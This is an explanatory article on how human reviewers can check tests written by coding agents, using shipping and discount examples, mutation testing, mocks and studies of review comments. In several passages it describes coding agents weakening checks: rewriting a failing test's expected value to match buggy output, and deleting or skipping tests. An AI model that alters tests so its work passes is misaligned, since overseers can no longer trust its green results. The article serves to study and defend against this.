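# Human review of test code, and how far it can check tests written by coding agents

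## Tests, code review and the errors that tests can hide

Software developers check their programs largely with test code, which runs production code (the code that does the program's work for its users) on chosen inputs and checks the results. In code review, a person other than the author reads a proposed change before it goes into the project. Coding agents, language-model systems that edit files, run commands and submit changes largely by themselves, now often write production code and its tests together. The reviewer is then often the last check on whether the tests verify the right behaviour.

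### A five-line test

Suppose a shop wants orders of 50 dollars or more to ship free, and every other order to pay 5 dollars for delivery. A programmer writes a function, `shipping_cost`, which returns 0 when the cart's total is at least 50 and returns 5 otherwise. That function is production code. A test for it, in the language Python, could look like this:

```python
def test_order_of_exactly_50_ships_free():
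    cart = Cart()
    cart.add("kettle", price=50)
    cost = shipping_cost(cart)
    assert cost == 0
```

The second and third lines build a cart with one $50 kettle in it. The fourth runs the production code. The last line is the assertion, a condition the result must meet for the test to pass.

A unit test exercises one small piece of a program by itself. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, divides such a test into a prefix, which sets up the objects and calls the code being tested, and an oracle, which encodes the expected behaviour. More generally, a test oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right, which in most tests is the assertion.

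The 0 in the last line has to come from the intended behaviour, which is what the people who asked for the program want it to do, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The programmer cannot get it by running `shipping_cost` and copying the answer, since that only shows what the function does. Here the shop wrote down what it wanted in one clear sentence. Many requests are vaguer, and Chu and colleagues list ambiguous specifications among the sources of incorrect assertions in tests that language models write.

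### From pull request to merge

On most shared projects, a developer who wants to change `shipping_cost` edits a separate copy of the code and then opens a pull request. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that others can discuss before it is merged into the project. It shows the changed lines of every file, including test files.

Opening a pull request usually triggers continuous integration, in which a server automatically builds the program with the proposed changes, runs the tests and posts the result, green if they all passed and red if any failed. Reviewers read the changed lines, ask questions and request corrections, and each corrected version goes through continuous integration again. Once the reviewers approve the change, someone merges it, though some projects automate this step. *When Testing Meets Code Review* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018) studied three large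 open-source projects that use Gerrit, a review tool that merges a change automatically when all its reviewers have accepted it.

A green result means only that the production code satisfied the assertions somebody wrote, on the inputs somebody chose. Running the tests can't show whether the code or the assertions match what the shop wanted. A pull request can also change tests along with production code, and then whoever wrote the change helps decide what it must pass.

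### False alarms and silent errors

Tests are code, and people get them wrong in two ways. A test can fail when the production code is right (a false alarm) or pass when the production code is wrong (a silent error).

The kettle example shows both. Suppose the programmer mistakenly writes `> 50` where the shop's rule requires `>= 50`, so a customer whose order is exactly 50 dollars pays for delivery. The table gives the results of three versions of the test, each with a different ending, on the correct code and the incorrect code.

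| Last line of the test | Right code (`>= 50`) | Wrong code (`> 50`) |
|---|---|---|
| `assert cost == 0` | passes | fails, as it should |
| no assertion at all | passes | passes (silent error) |
| `assert cost == 5` | fails (false alarm) | passes (silent error) |

The bottom row is the worst case. The assertion matches the faulty code, so the test passes until somebody fixes the code. The test then fails, and the fix looks like the mistake. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) uses the word "misguided" for tests like this, which pass on the buggy code and fail on the corrected version.

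False alarms are annoying, but they do get attention: a red result holds up somebody's work until somebody investigates. Nothing reports a silent error.

Vahabzadeh, Milani Fard and Mesbah (2015), in *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Test Code*, looked for both kinds in the records of the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. They collected 5,556 reports of fixed bugs that concerned test code and had led to no change in production code. The reports came from 211 of the foundation's 448 sub-projects. They drew a random sample of 499 and were able to classify 443, spending about 12 minutes on each to read the discussion, the fix and the source code.

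Of the 443 bugs, 428 (97%) were false alarms and 15 (3%) were silent errors. A quarter of the false alarms were mismatches between the test and what the specification or the production code required. Another 21% were "flaky" tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code, and 18% came from the environment, typically a test that worked on Unix and broke on Windows.

The silent errors were more uniform. Ten of the 15 were in the assertions. Six tests lacked an assertion they needed, and four checked the wrong condition or variable. In the other five, the test never ran the production code through the intended scenario. One of these, from the Jackrabbit project, ran its queries in a session where the test data was not visible, so every query came back empty.

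Some of these bugs are tiny. In one HBase test, the author typed `i` instead of `j` in a loop condition, so the assertion inside the loop never ran. Another test, in Accumulo, started some jobs without checking whether they succeeded. The jobs had been failing all along, and the test failed once the developers added the check. Two of the 15 silent errors hid a real bug in production code in this way.

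The true share of test bugs that are silent is presumably higher than 3%, because the sample holds only bugs that somebody noticed, reported and fixed. How much higher cannot be estimated from this kind of data. Vahabzadeh and colleagues say that silent bugs are much harder to detect and report, since nobody has a reason to go looking for them. FindBugs, a popular program at the time that scans Java code for common mistakes, found none of the 50 test bugs they tried it on.

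Spadini and colleagues asked whether test files are less likely to contain bugs than production files. They built a statistical model to predict which files would have bugs, using nine attributes such as a file's size and how much it had recently changed. Whether the file was a test was the weakest predictor. They concluded that test files deserve as much care in review as production files, though they also found that reviewers discuss test files less.

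### When one agent writes both sides

The silent errors at Apache were mostly slips, such as a forgotten check or a mistyped loop variable. Agents also leave out checks, and *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) reports that many of the test files they add to projects lack strong assertions. A worse case is a test with a precise assertion that contains the same error as the code.

An agent given the shop's request might read "50 dollars or more" as "more than 50 dollars" and write `> 50`. From the same reading, it would then write a test in which a 50-dollar kettle costs 5 dollars to deliver. This is the case in the bottom row of the table, and it involves no typing error. The tests would pass in continuous integration because the code and the test contain the same mistake.

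In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) formalize this. Let $S$ be the written specification and $\hat{S}$ the agent's interpretation of it. The agent derives both the program $P$ and the tests $T$ from $\hat{S}$. If $\hat{S} \neq S$, then $P$ can pass every test in $T$ while $P$ and $T$ both contradict $S$.

It may help to put the point in terms of evidence. An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. An agent that keeps working until its own tests pass will usually end on green whether it understood the request or misread it, so the ratio

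$$\frac{\Pr(\text{green} \mid \text{understood})}{\Pr(\text{green} \mid \text{misread})}$$

is close to 1, and a green result says almost nothing about which of the two happened. It still has some use. It rules out many cases in which the code fails to do what the agent itself meant it to do.

Human programmers who write both the code and its tests can also carry one misunderstanding into both. Sion and April note that testing practice has long advised against programmers testing their own code, while standards for critical software require verification by people independent of the developers. When an agent writes both the code and the tests, though, there may be nobody else in the process who has thought about the request.

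In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) ran the most direct experiment on whether models' tests miss more faults when written after the code. They collected faulty programs that five language models had written for standard programming exercises, favouring faults that few of the exercises' own tests exposed. The models then wrote tests either in the same conversation, where the faulty program appeared as their own earlier answer, or in a new one that contained only the task description. A fault counted as detected if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written from the description alone.

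Neither the number of tests nor their coverage explains the gap. Coverage, the share of production code that the tests execute, averaged above 95% in both conditions for every model. This suggests that the assertions account for the gap, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not directly measure whether the assertions were correct. Most of the models were small, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the exercises were short. Hiding the code from the model helped, but the tests still missed three quarters of these faults, which were admittedly hard.

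*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger agents on larger work. It gave ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 73 tasks in which the agent extends one feature of a real project through several successive requests. After each request, the study ran tests hidden from the agent. The agents finished on a passing run of their own tests 73.8% of the time. Of those cases, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all cases, so an agent's passing tests were almost no help in predicting whether its code would pass the hidden ones.

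Part of that figure comes from agents building on their own earlier mistakes without noticing them. Where the previous step had been sound, the hidden tests failed less often, but still in 28.7% of the green cases. Wang and colleagues then looked at 239 cases with no failure in the previous step, where the agent's checks touched every stated requirement and its tests passed, but the hidden tests failed. They attributed 54.4% of these to wrong logic or a misread specification. Because that category combines the two, it doesn't show how often the cause was a misreading. In a closer look at 60 cases, the behaviour that the agent got wrong was stated in the specifications in 34 cases and followed from them in another 12.

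In a smaller study, *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had three models write tests first and then revise code and tests together. In most of the failures, the final code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's. When the researchers ran those agent-written tests against the correct code, some passed, meaning they were too weak to expose the fault, and others failed, meaning the tests were wrong. These are the cases in the middle and bottom rows of the kettle table.

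The shared misreading never appeared, however, in Sion and April's own experiment. Their agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, built three small services from precise specifications of ten requirements each, and its code was correct in all 15 runs. Its tests were incomplete. They detected 85.1% of 46 seeded bugs, which are errors put into code on purpose to see whether a check finds them. A second copy of the same model, in a fresh conversation, wrote tests that detected 95.4%. Sion and April suggest that the precise specifications may have prevented misreadings. That seems right, but it makes the result weak evidence about vague requests. The mechanism is clear and the indirect evidence for it is decent, but how often it occurs in everyday work is unknown.

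How much it helps to have another model do the checking depends on whether the two models miss the same errors. If each misses one error in ten, independently, both will miss about one in a hundred. If they miss the same errors, the rate stays at one in ten. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) raises the problem of shared errors as an objection to AI reviewers that see only the code and have no outside statement of what it should do. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a system that gives testing and repair to separate agents, and acknowledges that the two "can still share a mistaken interpretation of the issue". In Sion and April's experiment, a model from a different company did no better than the original agent's own tests, but the experiment used only one pair of models, so the second may simply have been weaker at the job.

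A human reviewer might be better placed to supply the independent check that an agent's tests lack. The person reviewing the pull request may have made the request or talked to the shop, and so may know what the shop wanted without relying on the agent's interpretation. They can then object to `assert cost == 5` next to a 50-dollar kettle without running anything. But this only works if they open the test file, compare the assertion with the intended behaviour rather than with the code beside it, and notice the discrepancy among perhaps hundreds of other changed lines. Sion and April doubt that line-by-line review can keep pace with agents, and would rather have people approve a list of required guarantees before any code exists.

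## What a reviewer must check to confirm that a test encodes the intended behaviour

To judge a test, a reviewer compares the outputs it accepts with the outputs the program should produce. For an input $x$, let $S(x)$ be the set of correct outputs, $P(x)$ the program's actual output, and $A(x, y)$ the assertion, which is true if the test accepts the output $y$. $S(x)$ is a set because many requests allow more than one right answer. For example, if a shop wants its products sorted by price, two products at the same price can come in either order.

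$S$ stands for the intended behaviour, whether or not it is written down. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) uses "specification" in the same sense, to mean the true requirements rather than a document that may misstate them.

An assertion is *correct* if it holds for every acceptable output:

$$\forall y \in S(x):\; A(x, y)$$

It is *discriminating* if it fails for at least one wrong output:

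$$\exists y \notin S(x):\; \neg A(x, y)$$

A test with no assertion never rejects any output, so it meets the first condition, which is to accept every right answer, but fails the second, which is to reject at least one wrong output. The second condition is only a minimum. The ideal assertion accepts every output in $S(x)$ and rejects all others.

The research literature has its own terms for this, which are easy to mix up. Staats and colleagues call a test oracle "complete" if it accepts every right result and "sound" if it accepts only right results. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define both terms by comparison with a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but concede that nobody can know the ground truth except in trivial cases. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges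 of LLM-Generated Assertions*, use "completeness" for how fully an assertion captures a function's behaviour, which is closer to what the older papers call soundness.

The dangerous case is the silent error, a wrong program that passes the test:

$$P(x) \notin S(x) \quad \text{and} \quad A(x, P(x))$$

Continuous integration evaluates only $A(x, P(x))$, so it shows green here too.

### A discount with full marks

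Suppose a shop gives 10% off orders of 100 dollars or more. A coding agent reads this as "more than 100" and writes the following function and tests:

```python
def total_due(amount):
    if amount > 100:
        return amount * 0.9
    return amount

def test_large_order():
    assert total_due(150) == 135

def test_small_order():
    assert total_due(50) == 50

def test_boundary_order():
    assert total_due(100) == 100
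```

All three tests pass.

| Order | Should cost, $S(x)$ | Program returns, $P(x)$ | Test expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |

The assertion in the boundary test is discriminating, since it would fail if the program returned 80 or 95. But it would also fail if the program returned 90, which is the right answer. It looks as precise as the other two, and nothing in its form shows that it is wrong.

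Coverage doesn't help a reviewer confirm that the tests encode the intended behaviour. The tests for 150 and 50 already take both branches of the `if`, so line and branch coverage are at 100% before the boundary test exists. They would stay at 100% even if somebody deleted every assertion in the file, because coverage records which code ran, not what the tests checked. Chu and colleagues note that the goals of tools that search for high coverage do not directly encode what the program is for.

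Mutation testing is a more demanding measure. A tool makes mutants, which are copies of the program with one small change each, and runs the tests on every copy. A test that fails on a mutant "kills" it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Replacing the `>` in `total_due` with `>=`, `<`, `<=`, `==` or `!=` gives five mutants. The tests for 150 and 50 kill all of them except `>=`. The boundary test kills that one, because the `>=` version charges 90 where the test expects 100.

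But the `>=` mutant is the program the shop asked for. The wrong test raised the mutation score from 80% to 100% because it fails on the correct program.

The definition of the score explains why this can happen. In the notation of Staats and colleagues, a test suite $T$ with oracle $o$ meets the mutation criterion for a set of mutants $M$ if

$$\forall m \in M,\; \exists t \in T:\; \neg o(t, m)$$

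The tool builds $M$ from the current program, and the condition does not refer to the specification. A high score therefore means that the tests closely constrain the program's current behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct.

Mutation testing can still help a reviewer see which behaviour to check. Before the agent added the boundary test, the surviving `>=` mutant pointed to the one input that mattered, an order of exactly 100. Some companies show mutants to reviewers for this reason. The tool can identify the input, but the reviewer has to get the correct price, 90, from the shop's rule.

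In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) call tests like the boundary test "fault-enforcing" and set out to measure how common they are in real projects. They took 145 merged pull requests from three open-source Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted faults one at a time in or near the functions each pull request had changed. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test from the faulty code and had up to six turns to get it to pass while covering the changed lines.

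Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the resulting tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite and exposed the fault. The remaining tests gave the same result on both versions. These shares don't show how often wrong tests occur in everyday work, because every program in the experiment contained a fault and the procedure steered the model towards passing tests. The comparison between the two shares is more informative, and it would look worse under the usual practice. Many test generators discard any test that fails on the current code, which would have removed all the fault-exposing tests.

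### The list of checks

The table divides the reviewer's work into seven checks, in an order that makes sense for most pull requests.

| Check | What a tool can settle | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a statement of intent that does not derive from the code? | Which issues and documents the pull request links to | Whether the statement is what the requesters want |
| Does the expected value follow from that statement? | What the program returns | What it should return |
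| Does the test run the real code? | Which production lines this test executes | Whether a stand-in object replaces the behaviour in question |
| Does the test fail on wrong behaviour? | Whether it fails on the old code and on given mutants | Whether those versions are in fact wrong |
| Does the assertion require too little or too much? | Which altered versions pass | Which outputs the request permits |
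| Are cases missing? | Which lines no test runs and which mutants survive | Which requirements have no code at all |
| Did the change weaken existing tests? | Which tests it deleted, skipped or edited | Whether the requirement changed |

### Where the expected value comes from

In the discount example, the independent statement of intent is the shop's own sentence. The agent's pull request may also state the intended behaviour. Its description might read "applies a 10% discount to orders over 100", and the function's docstring, a short explanation at its top, might repeat this. Both would agree with the boundary test because the agent wrote all three from one reading of the request. Checking the test against the docstring therefore can't show whether that reading was correct.

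*LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 sources, makes this point about models too. If a model writes a docstring from buggy code and a second model writes tests from the docstring alone, the tests still derive from the buggy code. A reviewer therefore needs to know who wrote a statement of intent and what they were looking at, and can learn both from a link to the issue in which the shop made its request.

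The same caution applies when a reviewer uses another model to check an assertion. *Large Language Models for Software Testing*, a 2025 research roadmap, examined 20 methods for generating assertions and found that 75% put the program under test into the model's prompt. This is useful because a model needs to know how to call the code. But *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that models at the time were worse at recognising correct assertions when the code beside them was buggy. In one example, the model rejected a correct assertion and gave the method's expected return value as -2, which it had taken from the code.

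From the shop's sentence, the reviewer can work out in a few seconds that an order of 100 should cost 90, since 100 counts as "100 or more" and 10% off 100 is 90. It is safer to do this before looking at the function, because someone who has just read `amount > 100` may find it natural that an order of 100 costs 100. Redgate's *The Zen of Code Reviews*, a practitioner's guide, likewise puts comparing the requirements with the tests before reviewing the production code.

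Some tests make the expected result needlessly hard to derive. The chapter on unit tests in Google's book on software engineering shows one that expects a calculator to return 5 but hides the inputs in a helper function elsewhere, so a reader can't tell where the 5 came from. The chapter recommends putting the calculation, 2 + 3, in the test itself. It also warns against computing expected values inside tests. One of its examples builds a web address by joining a base address to "/albums". The base address already ends in a slash, so the result has a double slash before "albums", which is easy to miss until the address is written out in full.

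For the discount, a computed expectation could look like this:

```python
expected = amount * 0.9 if amount > 100 else amount
assert total_due(amount) == expected
```

This assertion repeats the function's mistake, so it will agree with the function for every amount. A reviewer can more easily check a literal `90` or `100` against the rule.

The finished file also doesn't show how the agent arrived at a number. The agent may have misread the rule from the start, or it may have written `== 90`, seen the test fail, and replaced the 90 with whatever the program returned. Either way, the reviewer sees `== 100` and can tell that it is wrong only by working out the expected value independently. Liang and colleagues warn that replacing the expected value in this way can erase the violation that the test should expose, and they want tools to treat such repairs separately from repairs to a test's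 setup. They also cite work that found a "self-repair trap", in which repeated rounds of repair favoured assertions that were easier to pass.

Occasionally a reviewer can derive the intended behaviour with hardly any knowledge of the project. In a SciPy example from Charoosaei and colleagues, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so calling the function in its default way raised an error. The generated test asserted that this error should occur. A reviewer could object simply because few functions are meant to fail in normal use. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-exposing ones, so a test that expects an error on ordinary input deserves a second look. An expected error is only a hint, though, because fault-enforcing tests still outnumbered fault-exposing ones by at least 2.6 to 1 in every project when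 the researchers set aside all tests that expected errors.

### Whether the test can fail

A test can contain the right number and still check nothing. Test code often replaces part of the program with a mock, a stand-in object that returns prepared answers, because the real part is slow, costs money or needs a network connection. Suppose the shop's `checkout` function gets its prices from a separate pricing object:

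```python
def test_checkout_gives_discount_at_100():
    pricing = Mock()
    pricing.total_due.return_value = 90
    assert checkout(100, pricing) == 90
```

This test will pass whatever the discount code does, because the 90 it checks comes from the line above the assertion and the real `total_due` never runs. A reviewer who checked only the expected value would approve the test, since 90 is correct.

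Mocks can make a test miss bugs or fail on working code. Google's chapter describes a test that checks only whether the program called a database's `put` method. The test still passes if a bug deletes the record straight afterwards, and it fails if a programmer switches to a different method that saves an equivalent record. The chapter recommends looking up the saved record instead, and using real objects wherever they are fast and predictable.

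Mocks also make tests harder to read as statements of intent. A reviewer writing on the Google Testing Blog (2010) made a habit of reading the tests first, as a specification of the code. This often worked, but the reviewer could not tell from some tests what the code was for, and those tests were often full of mocks. This is one person's experience, but it has become more relevant. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) analysed more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) made in 2,168 repositories during 2025, and found that agents were more likely than other authors to add mocks to tests. The study left it to later work to determine how many of those mocks were avoidable.

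A coverage tool run on the checkout test alone will show the problem, which is that no line of `total_due` ran. Coverage for the whole suite hides this because other tests run those lines. Whether the mock is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. If the test is meant to check that `checkout` passes on whatever price it receives, the mock is fine and the test's name is misleading.

The reviewer must also check that the test fails when the program misbehaves. Advinans' *What to look for in a code review*, a copy of Google's guide for reviewers, includes this check because people rarely write tests for their tests, so a human has to make sure the tests are valid. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* (2026) tells reviewers to require a new test for any non-trivial change to a program's logic, and that test must fail on the behaviour from before the change.

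That rule is easy to enforce because a machine can run the new tests on the old code. It rules out tests that could never have failed. In the discount example, if every customer paid full price before the change, the test for 150 fails on the old code, as it should. The tests for 50 and 100 both pass on both versions, even though the test for 50 correctly checks that small orders get no discount and the test for 100 is wrong.

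A careful reviewer might also break the code on purpose. Suspecting a mistake at the boundary, they change `>` to `>=`, and the tests fail. The tests do check the boundary, but they expect the wrong behaviour there, because `>=` was correct. A failure counts in a test's favour only if the changed code is really wrong, and the reviewer has to check the shop's rule to know that.

### Too little, too much and not at all

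Assertions vary widely in how many wrong outputs they accept. `assert total_due(150) < 150` is correct, but a program that wrongly took 50% off would also pass. Mutation testing is good at finding weak assertions, since a mutant with a different discount would survive this one.

A test that requires too much is harder for a tool to detect, because the tool would need a correct program that fails the test, and usually only one program is available. Staats and colleagues describe a test that requires exactly 1⅓ from a program that returns 1.3334. If 1.3334 is accurate enough for the application, the test rejects a correct program.

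Liang and colleagues illustrate both problems with a sorting function that must return its input in sorted order without altering the original list. A test that checks only the returned list will miss a function that alters the original, while one that requires a particular order for items with equal keys will reject a function that fully satisfies the request.

Assertions that state a general property can go wrong in subtler ways. Consider the idea that a bigger order should never cost less than a smaller one:

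```python
assert total_due(100) >= total_due(99)
```

Under the shop's rule, an order of 99 costs 99 and an order of 100 costs 90, so the correct program fails this assertion. The agent's program charges 100 for the larger order and passes. The assertion therefore enforces the fault, as the boundary test does, even though it sounds like common sense and contains no expected value that could be wrong.

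Kaufman and colleagues discuss an assertion that accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. The function under test takes a list of numbers and reports whether any two of them are closer together than a given threshold. If the function returns true, the assertion checks that such a pair exists. If the function returns false, the assertion checks nothing, so it accepts false even when there is a close pair. The assertion also skips pairs with equal values to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it should compare positions instead. Given the list [2.0, 2.0] and a threshold of 0.5, the right answer is true, and the assertion rejects it. Mistakes like this are hard to see by reading, and programmers in the researchers' experiment recognised incorrect assertions only about half the time.

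A test file can leave out an important case even if every assertion in it is correct. In an example from Redgate's guide, the requirement is to ignore extra whitespace around a category name. The tests cover spaces before the name, after it and on both sides, but not tabs or line breaks, which are also whitespace. The guide recommends that reviewers find at least one test for each requirement and then a requirement for each test, since a test without one may be a sign of code that nobody asked for.

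Testers choose inputs by grouping those the program should treat alike, taking one from each group, and adding the values at the edges. The discount rule has two groups, with an edge at 100, so a reviewer would look for tests at 99.99 and 100. A reviewer can also find gaps by comparing test names. In another of Redgate's examples, three methods out of four have a test for version numbers of two or less. Grouping the eleven jumbled test names by method makes the missing test obvious, even to a reader who knows nothing about the program.

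Coverage tools report lines that no test ran, and surviving mutants point to behaviour that no assertion checks, but neither can reveal a requirement that the agent left out altogether. If the shop also wanted to exclude gift cards from the discount and the agent wrote no code for them, there would be no gift-card code to run or mutate, so both scores would stay at 100%.

### Tests that the change rewrites

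An agent may also change an existing test. Suppose the shop has offered the discount for years, and a test already expects an order of 100 to cost 90. While tidying up the pricing code, an agent writes `>` instead of `>=` by mistake. The test fails, and the agent changes the expected price from 90 to 100. In the pull request, the change to the test appears as one edited number.

According to Google's chapter, tidying code, fixing a bug or adding a feature should leave existing tests alone, and only a change in the system's required behaviour should alter them. By that standard, a changed expected value in a pull request meant to tidy code is a warning sign by itself.

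GitHub's guide has reviewers look for lowered coverage thresholds, test commands altered so that a failure no longer stops the build, and tests that the agent removed, renamed or marked as skipped before they read any production code. Any change that weakens testing blocks the merge until somebody justifies it. GitHub's documentation on AI-generated code also warns of tests that are deleted or skipped instead of fixed. A program can reliably list all of these changes, and it can run the old test files against the new code. Both are worth doing because the new version contains no trace of a deleted test.

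Google's standard assumes that the existing tests were right. If someone later corrects the agent's `>` to `>=`, the boundary test will fail, and the proper response is to edit the test. The correct edit (100 to 90) and the incorrect one (90 to 100) look alike in a pull request, so the reviewer again has to check the shop's rule to tell them apart.

Wrong tests that get into a project also tend to stay there. Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 pairs, each consisting of a planted fault and a test that enforced it, through later pull requests, replanting the fault in each new version. By the end of the history they studied, 83% to 91% of the tests in each project still accepted their fault. Most of the rest dropped out because somebody had rewritten the faulty code, and only seven tests began to detect their fault.

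### When the rule is silent

The shop's sentence settles the discount example but leaves other questions open. Ten per cent off 100.05 dollars is 90.045 dollars, and the sentence doesn't settle whether to round that to 90.04 or 90.05. It also leaves open whether a 95-dollar order with a 5-dollar delivery fee counts as 100 dollars.

In these cases $S(x)$ is undetermined, so nobody can say whether an assertion about it is correct. Whoever writes a test that expects 90.05 is making a small business decision for the shop. The worst response is to accept whatever amount the code produces. A reviewer can ask the shop which amount it wants, or loosen the assertion to accept both until somebody decides.

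A program that crashes is almost always wrong, so recognising failures like this needs no statement of intent. For other failures, as Barr and colleagues note, the usual source of intent is written documentation, which is often partial and ambiguous but which developers are more likely to write than a formal specification. If the documentation doesn't settle the question, the last resort is a person who knows the informal expectations and the customs of the field. GitHub's guide gives similar reasons for having people review agents' work: a team remembers past incidents, odd cases and operating constraints that appear nowhere in the repository.

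Barr and colleagues remark that one could treat human judgement as correct by definition. This might be reasonable for the shop's owner, but it's less convincing for a reviewer who never spoke to the shop and is guessing what it wants. Such a reviewer can, however, use a test to turn a vague rule into a concrete question, such as "An order of exactly 100 dollars will cost 100. Is that right?" The owner can answer this without reading any code. Liang and colleagues describe a similar system called TiCoder, which uses people's reactions to proposed tests to clarify what they want while a model writes the program.

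### Why the cost grows with the number of tests

A reviewer's work grows with every test, because they must derive each expected value separately. Looking for missing cases adds more work, since the reviewer has to match a list of requirements against a list of tests. Barr and colleagues call this the human oracle cost and divide it into two parts: the amount to check, which rises with the number and length of the tests, and the difficulty of checking each item. Arbitrary inputs take longer to understand than familiar ones. For example, a reviewer can check the discount on $150 in their head but needs a calculator for $8,317.44.

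GitHub's guide allots ten minutes to reviewing an agent's pull request, including the build settings, duplicated code, one important path through the program, and security. If a pull request added 40 tests and each took half a minute to check, the tests alone would take 20 minutes. The guide also says that one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch.

Showing people fewer tests could make review easier, but it can also remove the tests they need to check intent. Barr and colleagues review many methods that shrink a test suite while preserving its coverage. The tests for 150 and 50 already cover every branch of `total_due`, so such a method could drop the boundary test as redundant. The program would then still contain the agent's misreading, but the reviewer would not see the one line in the test file that revealed it.

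A test can also replace many examples with one postcondition, an assertion that should hold for every input. For the discount, the postcondition would be that the total is 90% of the amount if the amount is at least 100, and the full amount otherwise. The reviewer then has only one statement to compare with the shop's rule. However, the check depends entirely on the reviewer judging that statement correctly, and the assertion about close numbers shows how much can be wrong in a single line.

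## Review records: how much discussion test files receive

Checking a test against what the shop wanted takes time, and on GitHub a person can approve a pull request without opening the test file. Review tools keep every comment, with its author, time and the line it refers to, but they don't keep a public record of what people read. To measure how much attention tests get, researchers have therefore mostly counted comments. People wrote nearly all the changes in the records below, so they show how reviewers treated tests before agents began writing them in large numbers.

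### How often reviewers comment on test files

Spadini and colleagues made the first large count of review discussion on test files, using reviews from Eclipse (a programming environment), OpenStack (software for running cloud services) and Qt (a toolkit for building user interfaces). Before counting, they built the bug-prediction model in which being a test was the weakest predictor. They scored each attribute of a file by information gain, which measures how much the attribute reduces uncertainty about whether the file has a bug, on a scale from 0 to 1. The amount of recent change to the file scored 0.753, its size 0.411, and whether it was a test 0.085.

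They took this to mean that tests are as likely to have bugs as production files, but a low information gain can't show that. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of test and production files, and half of all the files have bugs. If two thirds of one kind and one third of the other had bugs, the information gain would still be only about 0.08. They may also have counted some good test files as buggy in OpenStack and Qt, where they looked for changes whose descriptions contained words such as "bug" or "fix". Programmers often add a test in the same change that repairs production code. The Apache bug reports are a better reason to review tests.

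For the count itself, they left out bots, changes to 50 files or more, and reviews in which nobody had commented. In reviews that included both kinds of file, people commented on 68,338 of 157,507 production files (43%) and on 29,327 of 102,266 test files (29%). The odds of a comment are the number of files with one divided by the number without, and the odds ratio compares the two kinds of file:

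$$\frac{68{,}338 \,/\, 89{,}169}{29{,}327 \,/\, 72{,}939} = \frac{0.766}{0.402} \approx 1.9$$

Spadini and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.90 and conclude that test files are "almost 2 times less likely" to get any discussion. This treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. The probability of getting a comment was 43% for production files and 29% for test files, so a production file was about 1.5 times as likely to get one. The two ratios are close only when the event is rare, and comments in these reviews were common.

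The gap disappeared when a change contained only one kind of file. Reviewers commented on 48% of the files in test-only changes and 44% of those in production-only changes. Reviewers may be more willing to discuss tests when they have no production code to review as well, but the size of the changes could also explain why the rate for test files rose from 29% in mixed changes to 48%. Since the count includes only reviews with at least one comment, a change to a single file will usually score 100%, while a change to twenty files may have a comment on only one of them. If test-only changes tend to be small, their rate will be high regardless of how reviewers feel about tests. Test-only changes also had more reviewers on average than production-only changes, 5.15 against 3.95. The comparison within mixed changes is safer because both kinds of file come from the same reviews.

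OpenStack supplied 89% of the comments Spadini and colleagues collected, so their totals mostly describe one project. In *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the count on six GitHub projects, each written mainly in a different language: Pandas, Moby, Spark, Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow. They kept 68,892 pull requests with at least one reviewer comment. The table compares their figures with the older ones.

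| Files in the change | Study | Production files with a comment | Test files with a comment | Odds ratio | Ratio of percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | Spadini and colleagues | 43% | 29% | 1.90 | 1.5 |
| Both kinds | Sun and colleagues | 36% | 27% | 1.54 | 1.3 |
| One kind only | Spadini and colleagues | 44% | 48% | 0.86 | 0.9 |
| One kind only | Sun and colleagues | 39% | 38% | 1.05 | 1.0 |

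Sun and colleagues describe review comments on GitHub as more balanced between test and production files. The gap was narrower than on Gerrit because reviewers commented on fewer production files; the share of test files with a comment was also slightly lower. One likely reason is that Gerrit makes review compulsory, while many GitHub projects let people merge their own changes. The two studies also cover different projects and years, so the review tool may not be the cause.

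The projects differ from each other more than the two totals do. In mixed pull requests, the odds ratio was about 0.94 in TensorFlow, where reviewers slightly favoured tests, and about 2.9 in VSCode, Microsoft's code editor. Over VSCode's whole history, test code made up about 12% of the changed lines, but only 236 of 24,796 reviewer comments (just under 1%) were on test files. Sun and colleagues found nearly the same odds ratio in Grafana as in VSCode. Both projects use TypeScript, and they suggest that the language may play a part, though two projects are weak evidence for this.

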